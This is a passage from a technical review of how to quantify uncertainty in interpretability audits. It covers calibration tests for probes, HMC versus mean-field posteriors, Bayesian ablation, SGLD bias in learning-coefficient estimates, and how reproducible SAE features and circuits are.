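The prior needs checking before these tests are run. If the activations have a typical size of 1 and each of 8,192 weights has a prior variance of 1, the score has a standard deviation of about 90, so almost every simulated label is certain. Passing on such data would be weak evidence about an audit in which many statements are borderline. Posterior SBC would move the simulations closer to the real labels. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes a related proposal that adds small portions of real data to make the simulations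 more stable.

SBC averages over planted features of every strength, but an auditor also needs to know what happens when there is no feature. A second set of simulations could fix the planted weights at zero, a weak value and a strong one, and report coverage separately for each. When the weights are zero, the share of 95% intervals that exclude zero is the false alarm rate. Even an exact posterior doesn't guarantee 95% coverage at a fixed weight, because the prior pulls estimates of strong weights towards zero.

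To test what happens when the model is wrong, a researcher could flip 5% of the simulated labels or make them depend on a product of two directions. The researcher could also plant the feature in the activations by adding a fixed vector a·d to those of every "false" statement. If the activations are Gaussian with covariance matrix C, the correct weights are then C⁻¹(a·d), which can point in quite a different direction from d when activations are correlated. A researcher who compared the probe's intervals with d could therefore fail a perfectly calibrated probe.

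Testing a feature dictionary also requires simulated activations. The researcher would draw directions and sparse coefficients from the prior, sum the directions weighted by their coefficients, add noise, train a variational SAE on the simulated activations, and compare its posterior with the planted values. As with VICE's dimensions, the order of the features is arbitrary, so ranks are safest for quantities that don't depend on that order, such as the number of active features for an input or the noise-free activation along a fixed direction.

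Matching each learned feature to the most similar planted one would allow a more direct check of individual intervals. But the matching uses the true answer, so even exact posteriors no longer guarantee flat histograms. Planted features without a good match should also count as misses, since dropping them would overstate coverage. The same approach could test VICE's pruning rule. Among simulated weights to which VICE assigns a 95% probability of being above zero, about 95% should be above zero.

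None of the interpretability papers discussed so far reports a planted-feature test of this kind, although other groups may have run one. Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle for a linear probe, since a thousand small regressions need little of it and can run in parallel. A thousand SAE training runs would need much more. Fifty might be feasible, and each would yield thousands of intervals, but intervals from the same run share a dictionary and tend to be wrong together. For errors in the dictionary, the sample size would therefore be closer to 50 than to the number of intervals.

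## Comparisons with MCMC and exact posteriors

Comparing a variational posterior with a reference posterior shows how far off it is on the actual data set, whereas simulation tests average over many possible data sets. Most such comparisons come from Bayesian deep learning and concern the weights of whole neural networks, for which a good reference takes an enormous amount of computation. In interpretability, one group has computed an exact posterior over which units of a small network to switch off.

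### Sampling the weights of a whole network

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, tried to get the best possible reference for networks of a practical size, however much computation it took. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of MCMC that makes long moves guided by gradients. HMC treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a surface whose lowest points are the most probable weights. It gives the particle a random push, follows its path for many small steps, then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for errors in the path. Each step needs a gradient over the whole training set.

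The main network in "What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?" was a 20-layer image classifier trained on 40,960 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Each sample took 70,248 steps. The researchers ran three chains of 290 samples and discarded the first 50 from each, which left 720. This took over 60 million passes through the data, spread over 512 of Google's TPU chips.

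R-hat measures convergence by comparing the variance of all the chains pooled with the variance within each chain. It is close to 1 when the chains cover the same range of values. For the predicted probabilities, R-hat was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% for a second network that classified film reviews. But some individual weights had very large R-hat values, so the chains had not settled on the same distribution of weights. The samples are therefore a good reference for predictions, but an auditor could not safely use them to get an interval for a single weight.

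Izmailov and colleagues then compared HMC with methods that need less computation, using test images and images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. The table shows how often each method predicted the same label as HMC, and how much probability it typically placed on different labels from HMC (0 means identical predictions). The HMC row compares one chain with the other two, so its scores are roughly the best any method could be expected to achieve.

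| Method | Same label as HMC | Difference in probabilities | Same label, corrupted images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 70.9% |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 76.4% |
| Simplest stochastic-gradient sampler (SGLD) | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 78.8% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 75.4% |
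| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 71.0% |

Stochastic-gradient samplers came closest to HMC. These are versions of MCMC that compute each gradient on a small random batch of data and usually skip the accept-or-reject step. Mean-field inference was the furthest from HMC of the methods that average over many weight settings. In agreement on ordinary test images, it closed about 38% of the gap between a single network and HMC, while the ensemble closed about 71%.

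The ranking differs for the calibration of predicted labels. The ensemble and mean-field inference had the best-calibrated predictions on CIFAR-10, while HMC was underconfident: it was right more often than its probabilities implied. Mean-field inference was more confident than HMC, so its approximation error seems to have partly cancelled the posterior's underconfidence. Heek (2018), in *Well-Calibrated Bayesian Neural Networks*, had already found that neither variational inference nor MCMC gave well-calibrated predictions unless he tuned their settings for calibration instead of accuracy.

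HMC also had the lowest accuracy on corrupted images, slightly below even a single network. A better approximation to the posterior would therefore have made predictions on these images worse, which suggests the model or its prior was unsuitable for them. Lowering the posterior's temperature improved HMC's robustness to noise. On ordinary test data, Izmailov and colleagues found little need for low temperatures once they stopped training on randomly altered copies of the images.

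The ranking in the table comes from one network and one kind of data. It also covers only predictions, so it does not show how the widths of the mean-field weight intervals compared with the correct widths.

### Why shallow mean-field networks are overconfident between clusters

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that some mean-field errors remain no matter how well the optimiser works. For example, when the training data form two clusters with a wide gap between them, a sensible model would be less certain in the gap than at the clusters, but a mean-field network with one hidden layer often cannot represent this extra uncertainty.

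Such a network computes

f(x) = w₁ψ(a₁(x)) + w₂ψ(a₂(x)) + … + b

where each aₖ(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and ψ replaces negative numbers with zero. The proof uses the law of total variance to split the uncertainty about f(x) according to the weights in the first layer:

Var(f(x)) = E[Var(f(x) | first layer)] + Var(E[f(x) | first layer])

If the first layer is fixed, only the output weights and b are uncertain. The mean-field approximation makes them independent, so their variances simply add up:

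Var(f(x) | first layer) = Var(w₁)ψ(a₁(x))² + Var(w₂)ψ(a₂(x))² + … + Var(b)

Along any straight line through the inputs, each ψ(aₖ(x))² is zero up to some point and then rises like a parabola, or the reverse. Functions of this shape are convex, and so are their sums and averages. Between two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points, so this part of the variance cannot peak in the gap.

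The other part is the variance that comes from the first layer. The hidden units share no weights, so under the mean-field approximation they are independent, and this part is a sum of the variances of ψ(aₖ(x)), each multiplied by the square of the mean of wₖ. These variances are not convex, but Foong and colleagues show that they can rise only a limited amount on certain lines. The result is that for a point r between p and q,

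Var(f(r)) ≤ Var(f(p)) + Var(f(q))

This limit holds if the line from p to q passes through the origin and r is closer to the origin than either end. It also holds if the line runs parallel to one input axis, crosses zero on that axis, and r is closer to the crossing than either end. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it can be at most 0.14 at r, even if the correct value is 1. Correlated weights could avoid this limit because their errors could cancel at the clusters without cancelling in between.

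To check whether the exact posterior has the same problem, Foong and colleagues fitted a network with 50 hidden units to two clusters of points in two dimensions. They compared the mean-field approximation with two references, HMC and a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process is a distribution over functions that the network approaches as its hidden layer becomes infinitely wide, and its posterior has an exact formula. The two references gave almost indistinguishable results, and both were much less certain in the gap between the clusters. The mean-field network was as confident there as it was at the data.

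An earlier paper, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), found that a decades-old method, the linearised Laplace approximation, did far better in such gaps. This method fits a Gaussian around the peak of the posterior using its curvature there. The paper adds that the usual split of benchmark data into training and test sets does not adequately test uncertainty in these gaps, so a method can do well on standard benchmarks and still do poorly there.

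The problem can mislead researchers who use uncertainty to decide which data to label. Foong and colleagues tested this use on 11,934 measurements from naval engines. They started with five labelled examples and added the one with the highest predicted variance, 50 times. With the Gaussian process, this reduced the typical prediction error from 0.12 for random selection to 0.04. With a one-layer mean-field network, it raised the error from 0.15 to 0.94, about as bad as always predicting the average, because the selection missed whole clusters near the centre of the data. An auditor who used a similar probe to choose which statements to label could miss whole groups of them in the same way.

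### Whether depth removes the limit

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argue that the mean-field approximation matters much less in deep networks. Suppose that a network without any nonlinear steps multiplies two inputs by b₁ and b₂, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by a. Its output is (ab₁)x₁ + (ab₂)x₂, so it behaves like a single layer with weights ab₁ and ab₂. Even if a, b₁ and b₂ are independent, these two effective weights have a covariance of

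Var(a) E[b₁] E[b₂]

because they share a. Farquhar and colleagues prove that three such layers are enough to allow a correlation between any two effective weights. They also prove that a mean-field network with two hidden layers can match almost any distribution of predictions as closely as one likes, provided that it is wide enough.

Foong and colleagues prove a similar result, but their construction suggests why it might not help in practice. The last hidden layer has two units, one that outputs the desired mean prediction at each input and one that outputs the desired standard deviation. The output weight on the first unit is fixed at almost exactly 1. The output weight on the second has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so it produces the right amount of uncertainty everywhere. But nearly all the other weights must have almost no variance, which the ELBO penalises heavily because it includes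 the KL divergence from the prior.

Both groups tested whether variational inference finds good solutions, and they got different answers. Farquhar and colleagues used HMC to sample networks of about 1,000 weights on a simple classification task. They then fitted two Gaussians, one with correlations between weights and one without, to samples from a single peak of each posterior. The Gaussian without correlations fitted much worse for shallow networks, but the difference fell rapidly with depth. This shows that deep networks have approximately mean-field peaks, but not that their predictions in a gap in the data would be right.

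Foong and colleagues compared the predictions directly. Between the clusters, the standard deviation from mean-field inference was often about ten times too small, while at the clusters it was somewhat too large. Adding layers did not help. In another experiment, they started a deep network from a mean-field solution that had the right uncertainty in the gap, then maximised the ELBO. The network lost that uncertainty during optimisation, so the objective was at least partly responsible. A later thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), reports a more encouraging result. Its three-layer mean-field network showed significant uncertainty in a gap where a one-layer network showed little, though still less than HMC did.

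Farquhar and colleagues also collected results on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and concluded that correlations matter less in large models. The accuracies support this, but the calibration results are more mixed than the paper's description suggests. For one method, SWAG, dropping the correlations raised the expected calibration error from 0.020 to 0.046 in one network and from 0.028 to 0.057 in another. The paper calls this marginally worse, but the error more than doubled, which is a substantial change for someone who relies on the stated probabilities. A different mean-field method had a lower error than a method with correlations (0.029 against 0.080), although the two also differed in other ways.

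On this evidence, depth makes accurate mean-field predictions possible but does not ensure that the optimiser finds them. A researcher using a deep variational probe would still need to compare it with a reference.

### Why a small probe is different

These findings carry over only partly to a linear probe on a frozen network. The probe has a single layer of weights, so depth cannot compensate for the missing correlations. If the probe is overconfident in a gap between clusters of data, the mean-field approximation is not the cause, because even exact Bayesian linear regression has a convex predictive variance, as Foong and colleagues point out. For example, halfway between a cluster of statements about cities and a cluster about arithmetic, the variance of the score under the exact posterior cannot exceed the larger of its variances at the two clusters, so only a different kind of probe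 could express more uncertainty there.

A linear probe is also far easier to sample than the networks that Izmailov and colleagues studied. A logistic probe with a Gaussian prior has a posterior with a single peak, so the chain has no other peaks to find. With 1,200 statements and 8,192 activations per statement, one gradient takes about 20 million multiplications. A million gradients would take about 20 trillion, which a modern graphics processor could probably do in a few minutes.

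The auditor can shrink the problem further without approximation. With a spherical Gaussian prior, the exact posterior is the same as the prior in the 6,992 or more directions that the 1,200 statements do not cover. The auditor can therefore run MCMC on 1,200 rotated coordinates, draw the rest from the prior, and rotate everything back. Unlike the mean-field approximation, this preserves the difference between directions in which the data have narrowed the posterior and those in which they haven't.

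Probes with hidden layers are harder to sample, but may still be manageable. For small regression networks with 50 hidden units, Izmailov and colleagues needed only one HMC chain of 100 iterations, and it usually predicted at least as well as the alternatives. A probe with 50 hidden units on 8,192 activations would have about 410,000 weights. VICE has fewer, and a chain started from its variational solution would probably keep the dimensions in the same order, which a fair comparison requires. An SAE with a large dictionary is closer in size to a whole network, so a full HMC run would probably take too much compute.

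Faster samplers could extend these comparisons to larger networks. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) train several networks in the ordinary way and start a short sampling chain from each. Their sampler moves through the space of network weights at a constant speed, and the gradient changes only its direction. It ran up to about ten times faster than NUTS, a widely used self-tuning version of HMC, with predictions and uncertainty estimates that were as good or better. To get this speed, they dropped the accept-or-reject step, which forces a sampler to take smaller steps as the number of weights grows. They instead tune the step size carefully to keep the resulting error small.

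Their sampler still needs the whole data set for every step. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, adapt it to use small random batches. They prove that batching noise is harmless in the ideal case where it is equally strong in every direction, but otherwise changes the distribution that the sampler draws from. They tested this on ten-parameter posteriors with known answers. On a funnel-shaped posterior, the simplest version of their sampler had a squared bias of 0.014 with even noise and 0.453 with correlated noise. Rescaling the gradients to even out the correlated noise reduced the squared bias to 0.004, the same as for the full-data sampler. SGLD had a squared bias of about 0.14 with either kind of noise, so its estimate of the average squared parameter was off by nearly 0.4 standard deviations.

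For small regression networks, the 2026 paper uses the 2025 sampler as its gold standard. This is a sensible way to measure the error that batching introduces, but it cannot reveal errors that the two samplers share, and neither has an accept-or-reject step.

### Bayesian ablation, where the exact answer is known

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see whether its performance suffers. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, assign a probability to every possible combination of units to leave on. They studied a small network that predicts 2,896 features of 350 animals. The features fall into 36 classes, such as behaviour or habitat, and the network receives the class as its task. A layer of 24 units represents the task.

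A mask is a list of ones and zeros that marks which of the network's 24 units stay on. Nam and colleagues ran the network with all 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible masks on every task, which took nearly 100 GPU-hours, and gave each mask a probability based on how well the network performed with it. A unit that is on in almost all of the probable masks is needed for the task, one that is off in almost all of them interferes with it, and one whose probability of being on is near 0.5 makes little difference.

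Nam and colleagues treat all masks as equally likely in advance, so the ordinary Bayesian calculation would make a mask's probability proportional to the network's accuracy with that mask. They rejected this because the resulting distribution is too flat, with a mask at 95% accuracy only about twice as probable as one at 50%. Instead, they used the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, which makes the better mask 19 times as probable. They also considered treating all 1,013,600 predictions for a task as independent pieces of evidence, but this would have given nearly all the probability to a few masks.

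The choice greatly affects the stated probabilities. Suppose a network is 95% accurate when a certain unit is on and 50% accurate when it is off, whatever the other units do. For this same network, the probability that the unit is on is 66% by the ordinary calculation, 95% with odds, and almost exactly 100% if every prediction counts as independent evidence. No observation could show which figure is calibrated, because there is no true mask to check them against. An auditor should read the 95% as a score for how much the unit matters, not as the probability that the network uses it.

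Nam and colleagues defend the odds by showing that they agree with other measures better than the ordinary calculation does. Task similarity based on the odds had a correlation of 0.89 with a standard measure based on the activations, compared with 0.66 for the ordinary calculation. The odds also tracked the order in which the network learned the tasks, which the ordinary calculation did not. These results are reasonable grounds for choosing a score, but they are weaker evidence that the method works because they were used to help select it.

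### How close the learned sampler came

Enumerating every mask is impossible for larger layers, so Nam and colleagues trained a generative flow network (GFlowNet) to draw masks with approximately the right probabilities. The GFlowNet starts with all 24 units on. At each step, it either switches off another unit or stops, with probabilities set by a neural network. Training adjusts these probabilities until the chance of ending at a given mask is proportional to that mask's odds score.

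Training the GFlowNet has a lot in common with variational inference. Both use an optimiser to fit an approximate distribution, and both need only the relative scores of different masks, so neither has to add up the scores of all 16.8 million. But a mean-field approximation would treat each unit as independent, while the GFlowNet can represent dependencies between units because its choice at each step depends on which units it has already switched off. The GFlowNet also trains on some random choices, which exposes it to masks it would otherwise rarely sample, a safeguard that the usual variational objective lacks.

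The GFlowNet used about 1% of the computing power of the full enumeration. To test it, Nam and colleagues drew 100,000 masks from it and compared their frequencies with the exact distribution on three metrics. They did the same with 100,000 masks drawn from the exact distribution, to find out how much difference chance alone would produce, and repeated everything 200 times. In their plots, the GFlowNet's scores were almost indistinguishable from those of the exact draws. But its average score fell inside the 95% interval for the exact draws on only a minority of the 36 tasks:

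| Metric | Tasks with the GFlowNet's mean inside the exact interval | Tasks where the two intervals overlapped |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between mask frequencies | 10 (27.8%) | 16 (44.4%) |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (difference in probabilities) | 6 (16.7%) | 15 (41.7%) |
| Wasserstein distance (number of units to flip) | 3 (8.3%) | 5 (13.9%) |

If the GFlowNet had been exact, nearly all of its means would have fallen inside, so chance does not explain its errors on most tasks.

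The intervals in this test describe how much a score varies between batches of exact draws, so 27.8% should not be read as the coverage of a 95% credible interval. With 100,000 draws, the intervals are very narrow. Similarly, 100,000 tosses of a fair coin will usually give between 49.7% and 50.3% heads. A coin that lands heads 50.5% of the time falls outside that range, but treating it as fair would be harmless for most purposes. Drawing more masks would narrow the intervals further, and even fewer tasks would pass, although the GFlowNet would be no worse.

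The metrics also describe the distribution over all masks together. A more direct test for an auditor would compare the GFlowNet's probability for each unit with the exact one. With 24 units and 36 tasks, that makes 864 comparisons, and the enumeration already provides the exact probabilities. If the GFlowNet gives a unit a probability of 95%, the failed tests hardly matter when the exact figure is 94% but matter a great deal when it is 75%.

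The same enumeration could test a mean-field approximation, which would probably do well. Nam and colleagues found that dependencies between units reduced the entropy of the exact distribution by only 4.62% on average. The 24 units have at most 24 bits of entropy, so treating them as independent, with the correct probability for each, would add about 1.1 bits at most. This network is therefore an easy case, and layers in which one unit can substitute for another would be a harder test.

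Weak dependencies also make MCMC look more promising here than Nam and colleagues suggest. They argue that MCMC suits masks badly because flipping one unit can change performance abruptly and dependencies between units slow down samplers that update one unit at a time. They do not test this on their network, where such a sampler might have worked well. Their stronger objection is that MCMC has to run the network for each new mask it considers, while a GFlowNet can learn from similar masks.

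### When MCMC gives the wrong answer

MCMC already has a role in interpretability through singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different weights produce the same behaviour. Researchers use it to measure how complex a trained network is near its current weights, and to detect when the network's behaviour changes during training. The central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. It describes how fast the volume of nearby weights with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed increase in loss, ε, goes to zero. In the simplest cases, this volume is proportional to

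ε^λ

If the loss is w² for a single weight w, the weights with a loss below ε span a width of 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. The flatter minimum, which has the smaller λ, is called degenerate. Networks have many degenerate minima.

In practice, researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rises on average:

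λ̂ = nβ(average loss of the samples − loss at the trained weights)

Here n is the number of data points and β is a constant, usually 1/log n. The estimate's accuracy depends on the sampler, which for large networks is usually SGLD. At each step, SGLD moves the weights along a gradient from a small batch, adds random noise, and never rejects a move.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that the standard proofs that SGLD converges do not cover deep linear networks, which multiply their input by N matrices in turn. The proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows as the weights move away from the minimum. The loss of a deep linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than the limit allows. Earlier work shows that such growth causes a simpler relative of SGLD, which uses the full data set, to diverge.

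Deep linear networks are useful for testing because their exact λ is known. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five stochastic-gradient samplers on networks with up to about 100 million weights. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but many SGLD runs at that step size failed numerically. Two SGLD variants that adapt the step size to each weight, based on the optimisers RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less.

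In a set of smaller networks, SGLD estimated λ accurately at typical minima but underestimated it at the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive versions consistently overestimated λ at typical minima, which Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain. They chose each sampler's step size by comparing its estimates with the true values, which nobody can do for a real language model.

SGLD and the RMSProp version were also tested on individual attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in a small language model. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version visibly failed and returned no number, while SGLD could return a plausible but inaccurate estimate with no obvious warning. The true λ is unknown for this model, so the comparison was based on how stable and consistent the estimates were, and the RMSProp version did better. In the deep linear networks, the Adam version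 also got worse gradually, with no clear sign of a problem in its loss.

Running more SGLD chains would not necessarily reveal bias caused by the step size. Chains with the same step size can share the same bias and agree closely on the wrong value, with an R-hat near 1. An interval based on their spread would then be narrow and centered on the wrong value. Repeating the run with half the step size is a better check, because the bias should change.

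For a linear probe, an auditor can avoid these sources of bias. A data set of 1,200 statements is small enough to use in full at every step, and the auditor can keep the accept-or-reject rule. The main remaining risk is that the chains are too short. Since the posterior has only one peak, chains started from very different weights should eventually cover the same region, and the auditor can use R-hat to check whether they have.

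## Repeated passes, repeated training runs and ensembles

Interpretability researchers have repeated their analyses with fresh noise, new random seeds and resampled data, and the findings often change substantially. Few of these analyses report a posterior, so the evidence mostly shows how wide an uncertainty interval would have to be.

### Two passes through a variational SAE

A variational SAE computes a Gaussian for each feature's coefficient, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and draws the coefficient from it:

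z = μ + σε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, added this step to a Top-K SAE, a common design that keeps the K largest coefficients and sets the others to zero. The noise enters before the selection, so two passes of the same token through the same trained SAE can select different features.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus β times the KL divergence from these Gaussians to a standard Gaussian prior. The public code fixes σ at 1 and draws no noise. The divergence is then half the sum of the squared means, so the loss becomes

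reconstruction error + (β/2) × Σ μᵢ²

This is the loss of an ordinary SAE with an L2 penalty, a standard way to keep coefficients small. In a revised version of their paper, Baker and Li report that two independently built implementations of this loss agree once their details match. An auditor could still compute a "95% interval" of μ ± 1.96 for each coefficient, but the programmer chose its width, which would be the same for every feature and input, so the interval would contain no information about uncertainty.

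Baker and Li then turned the noise on. They started it at six different levels and trained 13 SAEs from different seeds at each level. Each SAE kept 256 of its 2,048 features per token. Two passes on the same token shared about 36 of their 256 features at the noisiest level and about 116 at the quietest, compared with 32 by chance. The corresponding Jaccard indices (the number of features both passes selected divided by the number at least one selected) were 0.075, 0.29 and 0.067. The noise also made the reconstructions much worse, reducing the share of variance explained from 0.90 to between 0.25 and 0.75.

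The main cause is that the coefficients near the cut-off are almost equal. Even the smallest σ the code allowed, about 0.05, was 80 to 540 times larger than the gap between the last coefficient kept and the first dropped. In one trained SAE, 24% of the selected features had a mean of exactly zero, so they were selected only because of noise.

A different selection rule made the features more stable but did not restore reconstruction quality. JumpReLU SAEs keep every coefficient above a learned threshold. Baker and Li compared noise levels at which these SAEs kept similar numbers of features. The overlap between passes stayed at about 0.7, but the SAEs explained only 0.68 to 0.79 of the variance, compared with 0.92 without noise.

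Repeated passes all draw from the same posterior, so their disagreement measures how wide that posterior is but cannot show whether it is calibrated. If a feature is active in 40 of 100 passes, the probability that it is present is not necessarily 40%, because the count depends on the noise level. The poor reconstructions do suggest that something is wrong, since draws from an accurate posterior should be plausible explanations of the activations. One likely reason is that the model draws each coefficient independently, so when noise removes one feature, nothing makes a similar feature take its place.

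Baker and Li suggest applying the noise to the selection decision, or using a prior that gives each coefficient some probability of being exactly zero, such as a spike-and-slab prior. Their experiments covered only one layer of one small language model, with one dictionary size and one sparsity level. They designed the noise experiments after seeing their first results. Larger variational SAEs could behave differently.

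### Retraining an SAE with a new seed

A second training run can change the dictionary itself. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in another, and called the feature shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both their encoder and decoder directions.

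Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. SAEs overlapped more when trained for longer and less when they had more features.

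Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automated test gave that explanation a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature's closest counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. An auditor who trained only the SAE containing this feature would have no reason to doubt it, even though they might never have found it with the other SAE.

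Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied this variation with 96 Top-K SAEs trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one SAE, they measured what share of the other 95 contained a similar decoder direction. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement, but the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules. With more training, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

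Unstable features had little effect on the network. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable and unstable features from the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token. Removing unstable features worsened predictions less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features. Unstable features also tended to be active less often and to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments. This is somewhat reassuring, although a safety auditor may be looking for a concept that is rare and has little effect on average.

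The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also described the unstable features of other runs well, so these features were not random. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern in simulated data with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the plane but divided it into different directions each time.

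In such a case, an auditor can be confident about the plane but not about any single direction in it. An exact posterior would spread over many ways of dividing the plane. A mean-field posterior centred on one dictionary would probably be far too narrow, because it treats the weights as independent, and rotating the directions means changing many weights together.

Some SAE designs are much more stable. Older SAEs, which use an L1 penalty instead of a fixed K, had almost no unstable features in the GPT-2 experiments, but they explained less of the variance (83% against 89% at similar sparsity). Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the features that recurred most often across runs. After a little more training, these explained nearly as much variance as ordinary SAEs.

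### Finding circuits in resampled data

A circuit is a subnetwork that researchers credit with a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with a later year than the one it mentions. To find one, they typically replace the signal on one connection, or edge, with the signal from an altered input and measure how much the network's output changes. They average this effect over a data set, repeat this for every edge, and keep the edges with the largest effects. Exact measurements are slow, so most methods estimate the effects from gradients.

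In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how stable these circuits are in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They drew 100 bootstrap resamples of each data set, sampling its examples with replacement, and used each one to search for a circuit. The average Jaccard index between the circuits was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The average index was 0.79 for new data sets from the same source and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

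Resampling the old data changed the circuits more than collecting new data did, which is odd because a bootstrap resample is supposed to imitate a new data set. The 0.56 is therefore probably a poor estimate of how much a circuit would change with new data. Even so, edge effects vary a lot across inputs, so there is plenty of variation for the bootstrap to pick up. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across inputs was typically about half the mean, and for the gradient-based estimates it often exceeded the mean.

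The analyst's choices mattered even more. For the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues found one circuit with 28 edges and another with 10 by changing how they altered the signals and averaged the effects. The circuits shared only three edges, yet their answers differed from the full model's about equally often (on 19% and 20% of examples). A posterior fitted under either set of choices would probably have excluded the other circuit.

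Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They also propose reporting a posterior distribution over circuits, with the resampled circuits as a first approximation. This approximation would capture variation from the data but miss variation from the analyst's choices unless researchers varied those too.

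### When different circuits do the same job

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that structural differences like these don't necessarily mean the network uses different mechanisms. They gave five Pythia models a copying task in which the model sees A B C D, later sees A B C, and should then predict D. They divided the tokens into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They then searched for three circuits per condition in each model, 75 in total.

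The circuits looked different even within the same frequency band, where the average Jaccard index between them was 0.39 in the largest model and 0.80 in the smallest. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less. A researcher who compared only the edges might conclude that the model copies rare and common words differently.

To test whether edges found in only one condition were specialised, Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the edges found in all conditions. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on words from their own band, which suggests they were not very specialised. On their own, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

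The test can detect real differences, at least large ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks on a task with two rules, one requiring copying from the prompt and the other requiring recall of a memorised answer. They first confirmed that the networks used different components for the two rules, and their method then detected the difference.

The circuits were not completely interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits found with rare words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rare ones. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. They did not test whether the model processes rare words differently at particular token positions or through particular features within a component.

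These results only partly answer Méloux and colleagues. The copying circuits mostly performed well, but the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of examples on average. The argument that two circuits may represent the same mechanism only helps an auditor if both circuits work. The results also depend on the method. With circuits of the same size, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a gradient-based method like the one Méloux and colleagues used recovered only 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy, while their own slower method recovered 79% to 99%.

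The uncertainty an auditor should report therefore depends on the claim. An auditor could be nearly certain that the model copies by matching the earlier sequence, even if the probability that a particular edge belongs to the circuit is close to 50%.

### Why a single peak cannot represent several solutions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of a network with more than one good explanation. The input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A or only B reproduces the network's output perfectly.

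Suppose a researcher wants the smallest circuit that works and considers the two units equally plausible in advance. The exact posterior then gives a probability of 50% to the circuit with only A and 50% to the one with only B. A mean-field approximation treats the inclusion of each unit as independent of the other. If each unit had a 50% chance of being included, a quarter of the circuits would contain neither unit and a quarter would contain both. The exact posterior gives those circuits no probability, so the KL divergence would be infinite. The only mean-field approximations with a finite divergence include one unit with certainty and exclude the other. The method would therefore give A a 100% probability of being in the circuit and B 0%, or the reverse, depending on where the optimiser started.

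The same thing happens with continuous weights. If a posterior has two equal Gaussian peaks whose centres are ten standard deviations apart, a Gaussian that covers only one of them has a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. The best Gaussian centred between the peaks has a divergence of about 3.3, because it puts a lot of probability in the empty space there. Minimising the divergence therefore produces a Gaussian that covers one peak, and the reported standard deviation is a fifth of the posterior's.

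Extra peaks are a problem when they support different findings, as they do in the two-unit network, but not when they differ only in the order of an SAE's features.

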